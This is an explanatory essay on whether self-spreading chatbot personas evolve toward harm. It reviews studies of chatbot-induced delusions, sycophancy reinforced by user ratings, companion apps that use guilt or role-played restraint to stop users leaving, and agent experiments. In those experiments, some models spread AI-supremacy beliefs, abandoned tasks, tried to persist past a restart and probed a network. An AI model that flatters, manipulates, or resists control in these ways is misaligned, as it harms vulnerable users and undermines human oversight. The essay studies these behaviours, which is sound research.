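Douglas replies that planning and selection aren't strict alternatives. People long followed useful food preparation methods and social norms without knowing why they worked, because selection had preserved the ones that did. Douglas expects an AI's own reasoning to explore only a small part of the possible messages, with worse feedback than selection gets, and thinks selection still accounts for much of the result. Selection would also have an advantage if companies got good at detecting malicious intentions, because patterns with sincerely benign personas that happened to spread well would still get through. Douglas is very unsure about this.

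This is a reasonable account of human culture, where food traditions pass through many generations in an unbroken line. But if most Spiral Personas arise spontaneously and cause few further cases, selection has had little chance to shape them. Shared themes can also appear before any selection, so the similarity between personas isn't evidence of selection.

Even if planning matters, Douglas's prediction about harm could still be right. A system that aimed only to spread would face the same trade-off as a parasite, and might find the level of harm that spreads it best sooner. A system with other aims, such as the user's welfare or its own survival, could settle on a different level however it spread.

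### Douglas's predictions at the end of 2026

*Persona Parasitology* makes four predictions. The first, which Douglas considers the most falsifiable, is that distinct strains should appear within about a year. Some might suit long relationships while others burn out quickly, or some might suit Reddit and others Discord. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If the same personas spread by several routes at once, that would count against the usefulness of the comparison with parasites.

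The accounts published in August and September 2026 fit the uniform picture better. TechRepublic describes similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and across models from different companies, and doesn't distinguish any strains. In 2025, the same dyads already often used several routes, keeping up a relationship, recruiting on Reddit and writing manifestos for future training data. The journalists and bloggers who described these cases didn't set out to compare routes, so they could have missed real differences. Douglas also allowed that strains might take longer to appear if the affected population stayed small, but accepted that the theory would then be of little use for prediction.

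A possible second strain appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days and that its agents seem to have created a religion called Crustafarianism. The religion spread by a different route from most Spiral Personas and uses lobsters and shells as symbols instead of spirals. But nothing on record shows that it descends from Spiralism. If it arose independently, it is a second example of chatbots producing religious material rather than one pattern splitting into two.

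Douglas's second prediction is that features that help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity, advocating AI rights and forming dyads, will persist while the spirals and alchemical symbols drift. The spiral was still prominent in August 2026. That isn't strong evidence against drift, because reporters who look for Spiralism will find people who talk about spirals and might miss a descendant that had switched to another symbol. Douglas also thought the spiral might turn out to be useful in itself, which would explain its survival.

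The third prediction is that patterns will evolve to evade countermeasures, perhaps within months. An early test came in 2025, when moderators quickly removed the dyads' posts from ordinary subreddits. Users often responded by creating their own subreddits, where many had hardly any readers. This got around the moderators, but it looks like the users' decision rather than the survival of better-camouflaged patterns. In May 2026, OpenAI added summaries of earlier safety-relevant context to ChatGPT so that it could recognize risks that develop over many messages. TechRepublic reports that newer models can still produce similar behavior under some conditions, but it doesn't describe any patterns that have adapted to the change. Successful camouflage would be hard to see, so researchers would have to look for the behavior without relying on its familiar symbols.

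Douglas's last prediction about harm is that there will be more very mild cases and a continuing supply of very harmful ones, with fewer in between. This is difficult to check from public posts because the harmful cases are dramatic enough to attract attention, while Douglas describes the mild ones as "quiet mutualists we never hear about". Even if harm were not changing, the cases that reached the public would tend to be the dramatic ones. A fair test would sample chatbot users whether or not they post, and follow them long enough to see how they fare.

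## What keeps a harmful private relationship going

Douglas expects private patterns to become mild because a user who breaks down stops coming back. But a chatbot can do a lot of damage without driving its user away, and only harms that end or interrupt the relationship reduce how often the pattern is copied. A hospital stay, a death or an angry break with the chatbot does this. Isolation, dependence and false beliefs that the chatbot affirms may instead make the relationship last longer.

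### Harms that end and harms that prolong

Both kinds are common in reports of harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Isolation appeared in 56.8% of the reports, delusions in 55.1% and compulsive use in 13.0%. Hospitals admitted 21.1% of the people concerned, and four people died by suicide. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* gives a wider count of at least 14 deaths linked to such cases.

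Among the 64 reports that said how long the person had used chatbots, the median was 12 months, though this may include months of ordinary use before anything went wrong. Morrin and colleagues didn't record whether people returned to the chatbot after leaving the hospital, so some admissions may only have interrupted the relationship.

Isolation appeared in 84.4% of the reports from relatives and others but in only 30.5% of those from users. This gap may arise partly because the form for relatives asked directly whether the person had withdrawn, and relatives may be especially likely to write about someone who has cut them off. Isolation may also have come before the chatbot use, since companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot.

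One person can suffer both kinds of harm. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists an adult with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder who used a chatbot as a mental health aid. The chatbot encouraged the user to cut off people who were helping, and the user ended up in the hospital with psychosis. Cutting them off would have removed the people most likely to interrupt the relationship before the user was hospitalized.

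A pattern can gain from such a sequence even if the sequence ends badly. Suppose that 1% of the remaining users of an ordinary persona lose interest each day, so the average relationship lasts 100 days. A second version isolates its users, which halves that rate to 0.5%, but it also puts 0.2% of them in the hospital each day, and those users never come back to the chatbot. In total, 0.7% of its remaining users leave each day, so its average relationship lasts 143 days. It has 43% more time to make copies, even though 29% of its users end up in the hospital. Selection would favor the ordinary persona only if admissions rose above 0.5% a day, and by then more than half of the second version's users would end up in the hospital.

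But a third version might halve the rate at which people lose interest because it is good for them. Its relationships would last 200 days, and it would outcompete both of the others. Someone who sleeps well, keeps a job and enjoys talking to a chatbot can keep talking to it for years. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work in which AI companions made people less lonely. If people come back mainly because a chatbot helps them, Douglas is right to expect private patterns to drift toward mutual benefit.

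This depends on users being able to tell whether a chatbot is helping. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Chad Nicholls, who asked ChatGPT for parenting advice and then began discussing childhood trauma with it. "I thought I was healing myself for the first time ever," Nicholls said. In the same conversations, the chatbot claimed that Nicholls had discovered a new way to train AI. Nicholls spent the next six months trying to build a therapy chatbot, often working until 2 a.m. and withdrawing from the family.

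### Nineteen sets of chat logs

The logs that Moore and colleagues studied give the closest view of such relationships. They recruited some of the 19 participants through a survey and received other logs through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with over 121,000 of the messages in one participant's logs. The 11 logs with usable dates each span between 11 months and almost three years.

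After reading the logs, the researchers drew up a list of 28 things to look for, such as a user treating the chatbot as a person or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They then had one of Google's language models read each message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how clearly the message matched each item. A score of seven was usually enough to count as a match, but most items about violence and self-harm required a nine.

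To check the method, three people judged each of 560 messages without seeing the model's scores. The model's labels agreed with the human majority's 78% of the time. But the majority also marked only 61% of the messages that the model had marked as matches, so some of the counts are probably too high. For suicidal and violent thoughts, two researchers reviewed every message the model had marked and kept only those they agreed on.

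Moore and colleagues report in their introduction that more than 80% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. Their chart, which averages across participants, shows more than 70%. Both figures cover more than flattery, because they include summaries of what the user has just said, which a good listener also gives. These summaries made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. It is more worrying that 37.5% of messages attached grand significance to the user or the conversation. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious.

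All 19 users expressed friendship toward the chatbot or romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within its next few messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. They also ran longer after claims of consciousness and grand significance.

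The analysis can't establish that affection keeps people talking. It compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through, when as many messages remain as have already been sent. The result therefore mainly shows that affectionate messages are more common in long conversations. Affection may lengthen conversations, or people may grow affectionate because they have been talking for hours, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured the length of single conversations, not relationships, and a year-long relationship can include hundreds of short conversations.

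The sample's more basic limit for our purposes is that it has no comparison group of contented users, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Those users' chatbots might have been just as flattering and affectionate, in which case flattery would explain why people stay but not why some of them come to harm. The sample also mixes private users with public ones, since some participants took their stories to journalists and one tried to found a church.

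The logs show that people with severe delusions can still use chatbots very heavily. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence can become confident of something false if the chatbot tends to agree. A user who treats the chatbot's agreement as evidence has a reason to return for more of it.

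### How people got out

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of an online community of people who had been through these episodes. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or grand joint projects. The chatbot's approval sometimes led them to see it as an "intellectual authority". They described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

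Concern from family often didn't help. A poster about the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists rejecting such concerns among the ways people became insulated from reality. It says little about what ended the episodes, though interviewees spoke of "the break" and of having been "just wrong". One had no plans to give up chatbots because they were too useful for work. Another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyze what had happened.

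Members of the Human Line Project's support group have told journalists more about how they got out of these relationships. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he warned government authorities in the United States and Canada, and became less certain when nobody replied. He then asked Google's Gemini about the claims, and it eventually answered that they were impossible.

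Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, waited on a beach for a soulmate who ChatGPT had promised would come. Nobody came, but Small kept believing for about another month. CBS News reports that the episode ended when the soulmate failed to appear a second time, at a bookstore.

Nicholls saw a television segment about Brooks. James, a man in upstate New York who gave only his middle name, had spent $900 on equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He remembered thinking, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me."

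In all four cases, something outside the relationship contradicted what the chatbot had told the user. This suggests that private selection may work against claims that reality can disprove, whether or not those claims are the most harmful. Users can eventually see that a promised soulmate hasn't appeared, but they have no similar way to check whether they once lived as an Egyptian priestess or whether the chatbot is secretly conscious. A pattern built on claims like these might therefore keep its users longer.

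Leaving can also be the most painful part of the relationship. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after ChatGPT wrote that none of it was real. Harm this late can't shorten the relationship, much as the trout in Wargo and colleagues' experiment died after releasing most of their virus.

These accounts come from people who escaped and then joined a support group. People who are still happily convinced would have little reason to volunteer. Michigan Public also heard two stories that don't include an escape, one from a woman whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot and one from a man whose marriage ended after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT.

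### When users' approval trains the model

Companies use people's reactions to their chatbots when they decide how the next version should behave. A habit that pleases users in private can therefore reach millions of other people without anyone posting anything. Douglas's four routes don't include this, and we have also left it out so far by assuming that a private pattern only has to keep one user.

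The clearest example is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by having it write answers to a prompt, scoring them with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

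Users' approval then affected the decision to release the new model. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the favorable results. The model turned out to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

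This kind of selection strengthens general habits, such as agreeing and praising, rather than copying any individual persona. Many similar personas could then arise from those habits. It also removes some of the protection that Douglas expects in private relationships. If a user rates a conversation highly and breaks down three months later, the company already has the rating. That rating can go on influencing models after the user stops chatting, as a manifesto left online can.

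Rewarding approval is still different from rewarding harm. Users presumably rate plenty of useful answers highly, and a company can change the signals once it notices a problem, as OpenAI did within days. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret what a chatbot encouraged them to do, but they may not regret it for a long time. Small described the weeks of past lives and promised romance as "a magical world", and would probably have reported being satisfied if asked then.

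Companies have also selected directly against some of this behavior. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, and the company has since added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Long relationships may benefit less, since OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company still needed to improve safeguards in long conversations.

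*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models by having them continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional episodes. The models still showed behaviors typical of those episodes. The test is demanding because each model takes over a conversation that had already gone wrong, and it doesn't measure how often new users' conversations would reach that point.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

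Unlike general-purpose chatbots, which have other uses, companion apps sell the relationship itself. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a direct reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues tested what six popular companion apps do when a user tries to leave. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

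On average, five of the apps answered 37.4% of goodbyes with emotional manipulation, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The replies included guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

It isn't clear how the five apps came to behave this way. Their makers may have designed them to, or the behavior may have come from training on fiction full of clingy lovers. On three of the apps, the researchers picked from popular characters. If those characters were popular partly because they were possessive, users had already selected for possessiveness before the test began.

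De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting, in an experiment with 1,161 people. Participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received one of six replies and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages.

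| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent after the reply | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest and didn't make them any more inclined to quit. The pleading and the grabbing also delayed people, but gave them a much stronger wish to leave for good. An app that kept whichever tactics worked would therefore probably end up with the manipulation that users mind least. This resembles Kennedy's argument that being noticed is worse for a pathogen than doing damage.

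The experiments also weaken the argument that people stay because they benefit. Participants who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they did not enjoy the chat more. In the other groups, anger explained some of the extra messages, and many people replied out of politeness while repeating that they wanted to go.

But an extra minute and a half does not amount to a harmful relationship. The second experiment asked people to imagine using an app, and they might act differently when really using one. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps lose many users in the long run. Tricks that delay a goodbye may do little to bring someone back next month. To do that, the app may have to offer something people value.

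### How common serious harm is

Most private use doesn't seem to cause severe harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 560,000 people. The estimate is the company's own, and it includes an unknown number of people who would have been ill anyway.

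*Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts conversations instead of people. In a large sample of real use, about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 2,100 contained evidence that such distortion had happened. Roughly one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

Neither kind of figure gives a person's overall risk. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study had 984 conversations, so a few people could account for many of the bad ones. OpenAI's weekly figure depends on how long episodes last. If the same people showed signs every week, only 0.07% of users would be affected over a year. If the signs lasted four months, the median length of symptoms in the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, new episodes would begin in about 0.2% of users each year. A weekly count is also more likely to include long episodes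 than short ones, so it would make harms that prolong a relationship look more common than harms that quickly end it.

These low rates fit Douglas's expectation that private use is mostly mild, but they aren't evidence that selection made it so, because many conversations never involve a relationship or a self-propagating pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, technical subjects such as software development make up about 40% of use and carry very little of this risk. None of these studies reports harm separately for people who keep a long relationship with a chatbot private and people who post about theirs.

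## What public posting rewards among human readers

For a pattern to spread through public posts, a user has to post it, moderators have to leave it up, and a stranger has to notice it, try it in a chatbot, keep using it and eventually post about it too. Harm to the person posting may make some of these steps more likely and others less likely. Alarming content may do the same, and it can come from someone who is well.

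### From one poster to the next

Suppose a user posts a seed 40 times and moderators remove ten. If 20 people read each of the remaining 30 posts, that makes 600 readings. If one reading in 100 leads someone to try the seed, six people try it. Lopez found that seeds worked about half the time, so about three of them get a persona. Perhaps one of the three keeps talking to it. About 30% of the cases Lopez tracked led to a project, so the original user produces about 0.3 new recruiters on average.

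Apart from Lopez's two figures, these numbers are guesses. Even the 30% is probably too high for this purpose, because Lopez found cases through their public posts and some projects did not involve recruiting anyone.

Because the steps multiply, a loss at one can easily cancel a gain at another. If a more alarming seed got twice as many readings but only 0.4% of them led to a trial, it would produce 4.8 trials instead of six. The table lists the likely effects at each step.

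| Step | Harm to the person posting | Alarming content |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts | Helps if mania brings more posts, hurts if the user breaks down or feels ashamed | Hurts if the user worries about looking foolish |
| Moderators decide whether to keep the post | Hurts if frantic posting looks like spam | Hurts |
| A stranger notices it | Helps if a breakdown attracts attention | Helps |
| The stranger tries it | Hurts if the harm is visible | Probably hurts |
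| The stranger keeps using it | Little effect, since the new user's own experience now matters | Depends on the new user |
| The stranger posts in turn | Little effect | Helps if the new user feels an urgent mission |

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the user who made the "personality sigil", shows how harm could increase posting. From April to late June, the user hardly needed sleep and felt invincible almost all the time. A broken arm from skateboarding didn't hurt. The user also wrote several blog posts about a basically impossible theory of physics and recorded an angry podcast. Someone in this state is in real danger but may post far more than a healthy person would.

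The same user later recovered and described the experience as a warning. In a Reddit post titled "I Apologize For All My Posts", which CivAI quotes, another user wrote that the chatbot had been inducing psychosis and that none of the user's own claims were accurate. In these cases, people who had been spreading the pattern began warning others about it, which hinders its spread more than if they had just gone quiet.

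One commenter suggested that users post because they think they are giving humanitarian aid to conscious beings in trouble. Lopez replied that altruism was part of it, but that many users were also acting on an inflated sense of importance, which the AI had planted and encouraged. Lopez counts this among the false beliefs that make the personas harmful. If Lopez is right, the same effect of the pattern both harms users and makes them post, which is the kind of link that Douglas's prediction depends on.

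Another commenter disagreed, attributing the self-importance to the users themselves. The people they had seen fall into AI psychosis already thought they were brilliant and overlooked, and the chatbot agreed with them. If so, self-importance would help predict which users post, but it wouldn't necessarily make one version of the pattern spread better than another.

Recruits may also join because the pattern makes them feel good. Lopez describes most believers as energized and hopeful, convinced that a new era is beginning and that they are special for being there early. A stranger seems more likely to try a seed after seeing a promise like that than after seeing evidence that its last user was hospitalized.

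Even a publicly shared pattern usually depends on private conversations. A stranger who tries a seed may spend weeks alone with the chatbot before posting anything, and a persona that drives people away in the first few days will produce few long-term posters. Public patterns therefore face much of the same selection as private ones, plus further requirements. Selection on the two would differ most if new users passed a seed on immediately, before they had time to be harmed or lose interest.

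### How far the posts reached

Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 covers Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X, according to TechRepublic. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that October, or roughly 80,000 for every case. If 30% of the cases led to projects, that would be about 3,000 projects. But the 30% comes from the accounts Lopez tracked. If those were the 115 recorded cases, Lopez saw only about 35 projects.

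These figures count people who posted, and Brinsa notes that many of them had hardly any audience. Removal from general forums did little to deter them, which Lopez found disconcerting, but it left them with readers who mostly already had a persona.

The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes these users as a cult-like community whose members connect with others who have similar visions. Members can encourage one another and swap seeds, so a community may prolong existing cases. It adds new cases only if it reaches people who weren't already involved. Selection within such a group would favor what believers enjoy reading, which may not be what persuades outsiders.

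Outsiders were sometimes cruel. CivAI quotes one user who described being "bullied bad" on the main ChatGPT subreddit while already depressed, and who added, "This is why I isolate and only talk to ai basically now." Posting harmed this user directly and strengthened the private relationship with AI. This could happen without the behavior pattern becoming any more harmful. If a survey found that people who post are worse off, hostile replies could be part of the reason.

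Chance also matters a lot when audiences are small. Suppose an ordinary seed attracts an average of 0.5 new users over its lifetime and a better one attracts an average of 1. If each new user arrives independently, the better seed still has a 37% chance of attracting nobody, and the ordinary seed does at least as well about half the time. The advantage would show up across hundreds of seeds, but only if people kept copying the better ones.

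### What audiences reward

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the closest thing to a selection experiment. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience when selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 training examples and 1,024 test examples.

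For each example, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different personalities, who explained their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. One training method trained the model to write more like the message most readers chose. The other also trained it to predict the readers' thoughts. Afterwards, another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the results for social media.

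| Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, trained on winning posts | 55.4% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, trained on comments too | 57.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama, trained on winning posts | 52.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama, trained on comments too | 52.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |

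El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen, or about three more posts in every hundred. Some of the false details were also small. In one example, a news article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80.

The other tasks gave more consistent results. Disinformation in campaign messages rose by 22–27%, and misleading sales claims became more common with both models. Both increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Trying to please an audience can therefore make a model less honest.

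Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, whereas training with the same kind of simulated audience made Qwen's less truthful. Public approval may therefore not always push truthfulness in one direction. Llama had started with over four times as much disinformation as Qwen, and training narrowed the gap. The simulated readers may have preferred a moderate amount of exaggeration, but two models are too few to tell.

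The simulated readers also had to choose one of two messages, but real people can ignore both. El and Zou checked their results with human readers only for the sales task, not for social media, the task most like posting a manifesto. In the sales task, people preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a real platform, Twitter, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, which it chose by predicting what the user would react to. The other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The participants rated all the tweets without seeing which set each came from.

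The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets typically differ from the average). The gap was 0.75 among political tweets. The algorithm also favored tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents or to the reader's own side, by 0.24 standard deviations. But Milli and colleagues found that participants liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, although they slightly preferred its choices overall.

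When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what people said they wanted to see, readers saw less anger and less hostility toward their own side, but about as much hostility toward their opponents. People apparently dislike some divisive content but knowingly choose other kinds.

Replying to a post is also different from recommending it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds, and recorded some of the users' reactions over 24 hours. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between users' own values and the posts they reposted was 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. For posts they replied to, it was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

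People seem to repost what they agree with, but they often reply to posts they don't agree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like when it ranks posts. The reactions came from only 149 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

If Spiral Persona posts work in the same way, alarming ones would get the most attention. If a hundred people replied telling a user to seek help, the platform could show the post to thousands more. Few of the people replying would try the seed, but some of the new readers might. This would help the pattern spread only if the readers who tried the seed outnumbered those the alarm put off. On Reddit, where Lopez found most of the cases, readers can also vote a post down, so outrage may do less to spread posts there.

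Posters also censor themselves. In *Broadcasting and Narrowcasting*, Barasch and Berger (2014) ran six laboratory experiments comparing what people share with a group and with one other person. People addressing a group tended to avoid anything that made them look bad, whereas people addressing one person shared more content that was useful to the listener. Barasch and Berger's explanation is that having a single listener makes people think more about that listener and less about themselves.

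People's wish to look good in public works against the idea that posting rewards visible harm. A user who wants to impress strangers is more likely to share a revelation than an account of losing a job over it. The long manifestos often include a modest disclaimer about the writer's lack of expertise, so even committed believers seem to worry about looking foolish. Patterns that make users feel and look special might do well in public, regardless of how they affect those users in private. But the people in ordinary experiments were not manic or convinced that they had a cosmic mission, and people who are may not find the same things embarrassing.

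None of these studies measured harm to the person who posts. El and Zou used language models as writers, so their study had no human posters who could be harmed. Milli and colleagues measured how tweets affected readers, and Epstein and colleagues measured whether posts matched users' values. Harmful content and harm to the poster can easily occur separately. An influencer may spread dangerous claims for money and be healthy, while someone who spends 16 hours a day writing gentle poems with a chatbot may be in serious trouble.

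The studies make it plausible that audiences favor some false or angry content. To support Douglas's prediction, researchers would also have to show that the same content harms the people who post it, or that posters who are getting worse attract more new users than posters who are well. Comparing one user's posts before and after a decline would help, because the user's writing ability and existing audience would stay roughly constant.

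### Why known cases mislead

The known public and private cases are hard to compare fairly because people learn of them in different ways. Anyone searching Reddit can find a user who posts manifestos, whether that user is doing well or in crisis. A private user who is doing well has no reason to tell anyone, so private cases become known mainly when they end in a clinic, a court or the news.

All the numbers in this table are invented. Suppose that posting is associated with twice the risk of serious harm, which affects 10% of public users and 5% of private users. Suppose also that there are ten times as many private users as public ones, and that researchers find half of all public cases but very few private ones.

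| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Users seriously harmed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance that a serious case comes to light | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that any other case comes to light | 50% | 0.02% |
| Known serious cases | 500 | 100 |
| Other known cases | 4,500 | 19 |
| Serious share of known cases | 10% | 84% |

Private use is half as dangerous as public use, but it looks more than eight times as dangerous when judged by the share of known cases that are serious. Private use causes five times as many serious cases as public use, but counting only the known ones makes it seem the other way around. More cases of the same kind wouldn't fix either error.

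The private cases on record seem to have passed through this sort of filter. Michigan Public reports that the Human Line support group has around 200 members, some recovering and others there because of a friend or relative. The worst of their stories involve involuntary hospitalizations, broken marriages, disappearances and deaths. People join a support group because of experiences like these, so we can't use them to estimate how often private relationships turn out this way.

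Brinsa argues that "the deeper risk is private" and cites recent cases. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide, and his father is suing Google. According to the complaint, Gavalas had come to believe that Gemini was his conscious wife. Michael Lines survived an overdose and is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion during a manic episode. The BBC reported that Adam Hourican went outside at 3 a.m. with a hammer and a knife because a Grok character had allegedly told him that people were coming to kill him. Brinsa may be right, but we know about these cases because they led to lawsuits or a journalist reported them, and the courts haven't ruled on the allegations.

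Larger collections can have the same problem. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes RAND staff's analysis of 43 cases of AI psychosis. The analysis can help explain how conversations reinforce delusions, but every case is serious by definition, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of harm in any group of users.

Public cases aren't a fair sample of posters either. Lopez began by asking what chatbots were doing with people who had become psychotic, and according to Gizmodo, citing a Rolling Stone report, came across the community while tracking examples of AI psychosis. The search therefore started from severe harm, though it later turned up many milder cases. Since people tend to hide what makes them look bad, some posters are probably doing worse than their posts suggest.

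About half of the accounts Lopez tracked stopped posting about the Spiral, and their public profiles often don't show why. The owners may have recovered, become bored, carried on in private or ended up in the hospital. If harm makes people stop posting, a search for active accounts will miss some of the worst public cases.

Even a complete list of users wouldn't show what effect posting has. Lopez found that the strongest predictors of having a Spiral Persona included heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism. If these also make people more likely to post, posters would be worse off than private users before they posted anything. Mania can also make people post more, so the harm may come before the posting. Researchers would therefore need to know when each user's problems began and when that user first posted.

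## Posts that AI agents and future models read

AI agents can read and answer public posts within seconds, and developers may train later language models on them. Douglas expects these routes to limit harm the least, because no human has to stay well for the pattern to keep spreading. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas adds that many of the worst human pandemics came from other animals. But killing people does not help a virus that lives in animals to spread, so this comparison suggests that selection would allow harm to humans, not that it would favor it.

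### Six agents on a coding project

The most direct evidence on spread between AI systems comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who call self-propagating ideas "mind viruses". In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project, taking tasks from a queue, writing files in a common workspace and messaging one another if they chose. The researchers infected one agent by instructing it to hold a belief and spread it, and gave that agent no tools except private messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

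Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The harmful ones were that AI should dominate humans and that a particular country should dominate the world. To find instructions that spread well, the researchers had a language model revise them over several generations and kept the most successful versions.

The researchers judged infection from a private memory file that each agent kept. Just before the end, the agents learned that they were about to lose everything else and could add to this file. Another language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For the whale belief, an agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a new argument or a conservation project. The researchers didn't rely on the agents' messages because agents sometimes played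 along in conversation without adopting the belief.

The benign beliefs generally spread in all the models tested, but the harmful ones spread only in some. Belief in AI supremacy spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also spread much less when the agent that held the belief could message only one teammate, which then had to convince the others.

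Infection could change what the whole team did. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 started designing software to translate whale calls. In another, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks for the cause of AI supremacy and tried to make their new instructions survive a restart. Seriously harmful actions were rare. The most worrying, an attempt to probe the surrounding computer network, occurred in one of 20 trials. Agents with harmful beliefs often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined.

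### Chains of brief meetings

The second experiment tested whether an idea could pass through a long chain of agents. Two agents met, had ten turns each to exchange messages, and then lost all memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. One of these, the "soul" file, became part of the agent's instructions the next time it ran. An agent counted as infected if its files would probably lead it to spread the idea again. Each newly infected agent then met others that had not encountered the idea, and the chain continued for up to ten steps.

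In one version, the researchers let the content change as it spread and questioned the infected agents to see how much of the original belief remained. Many messages kept spreading just as well while their ideology faded. A message about the rights of AI systems turned into a general practice of treating other agents as real. A claim about American dominance became an observation about the type of computer system the agents ran on. Agents mixed the messages with their existing instructions and reworded them to be more acceptable. Messages that agents copied word for word changed less.

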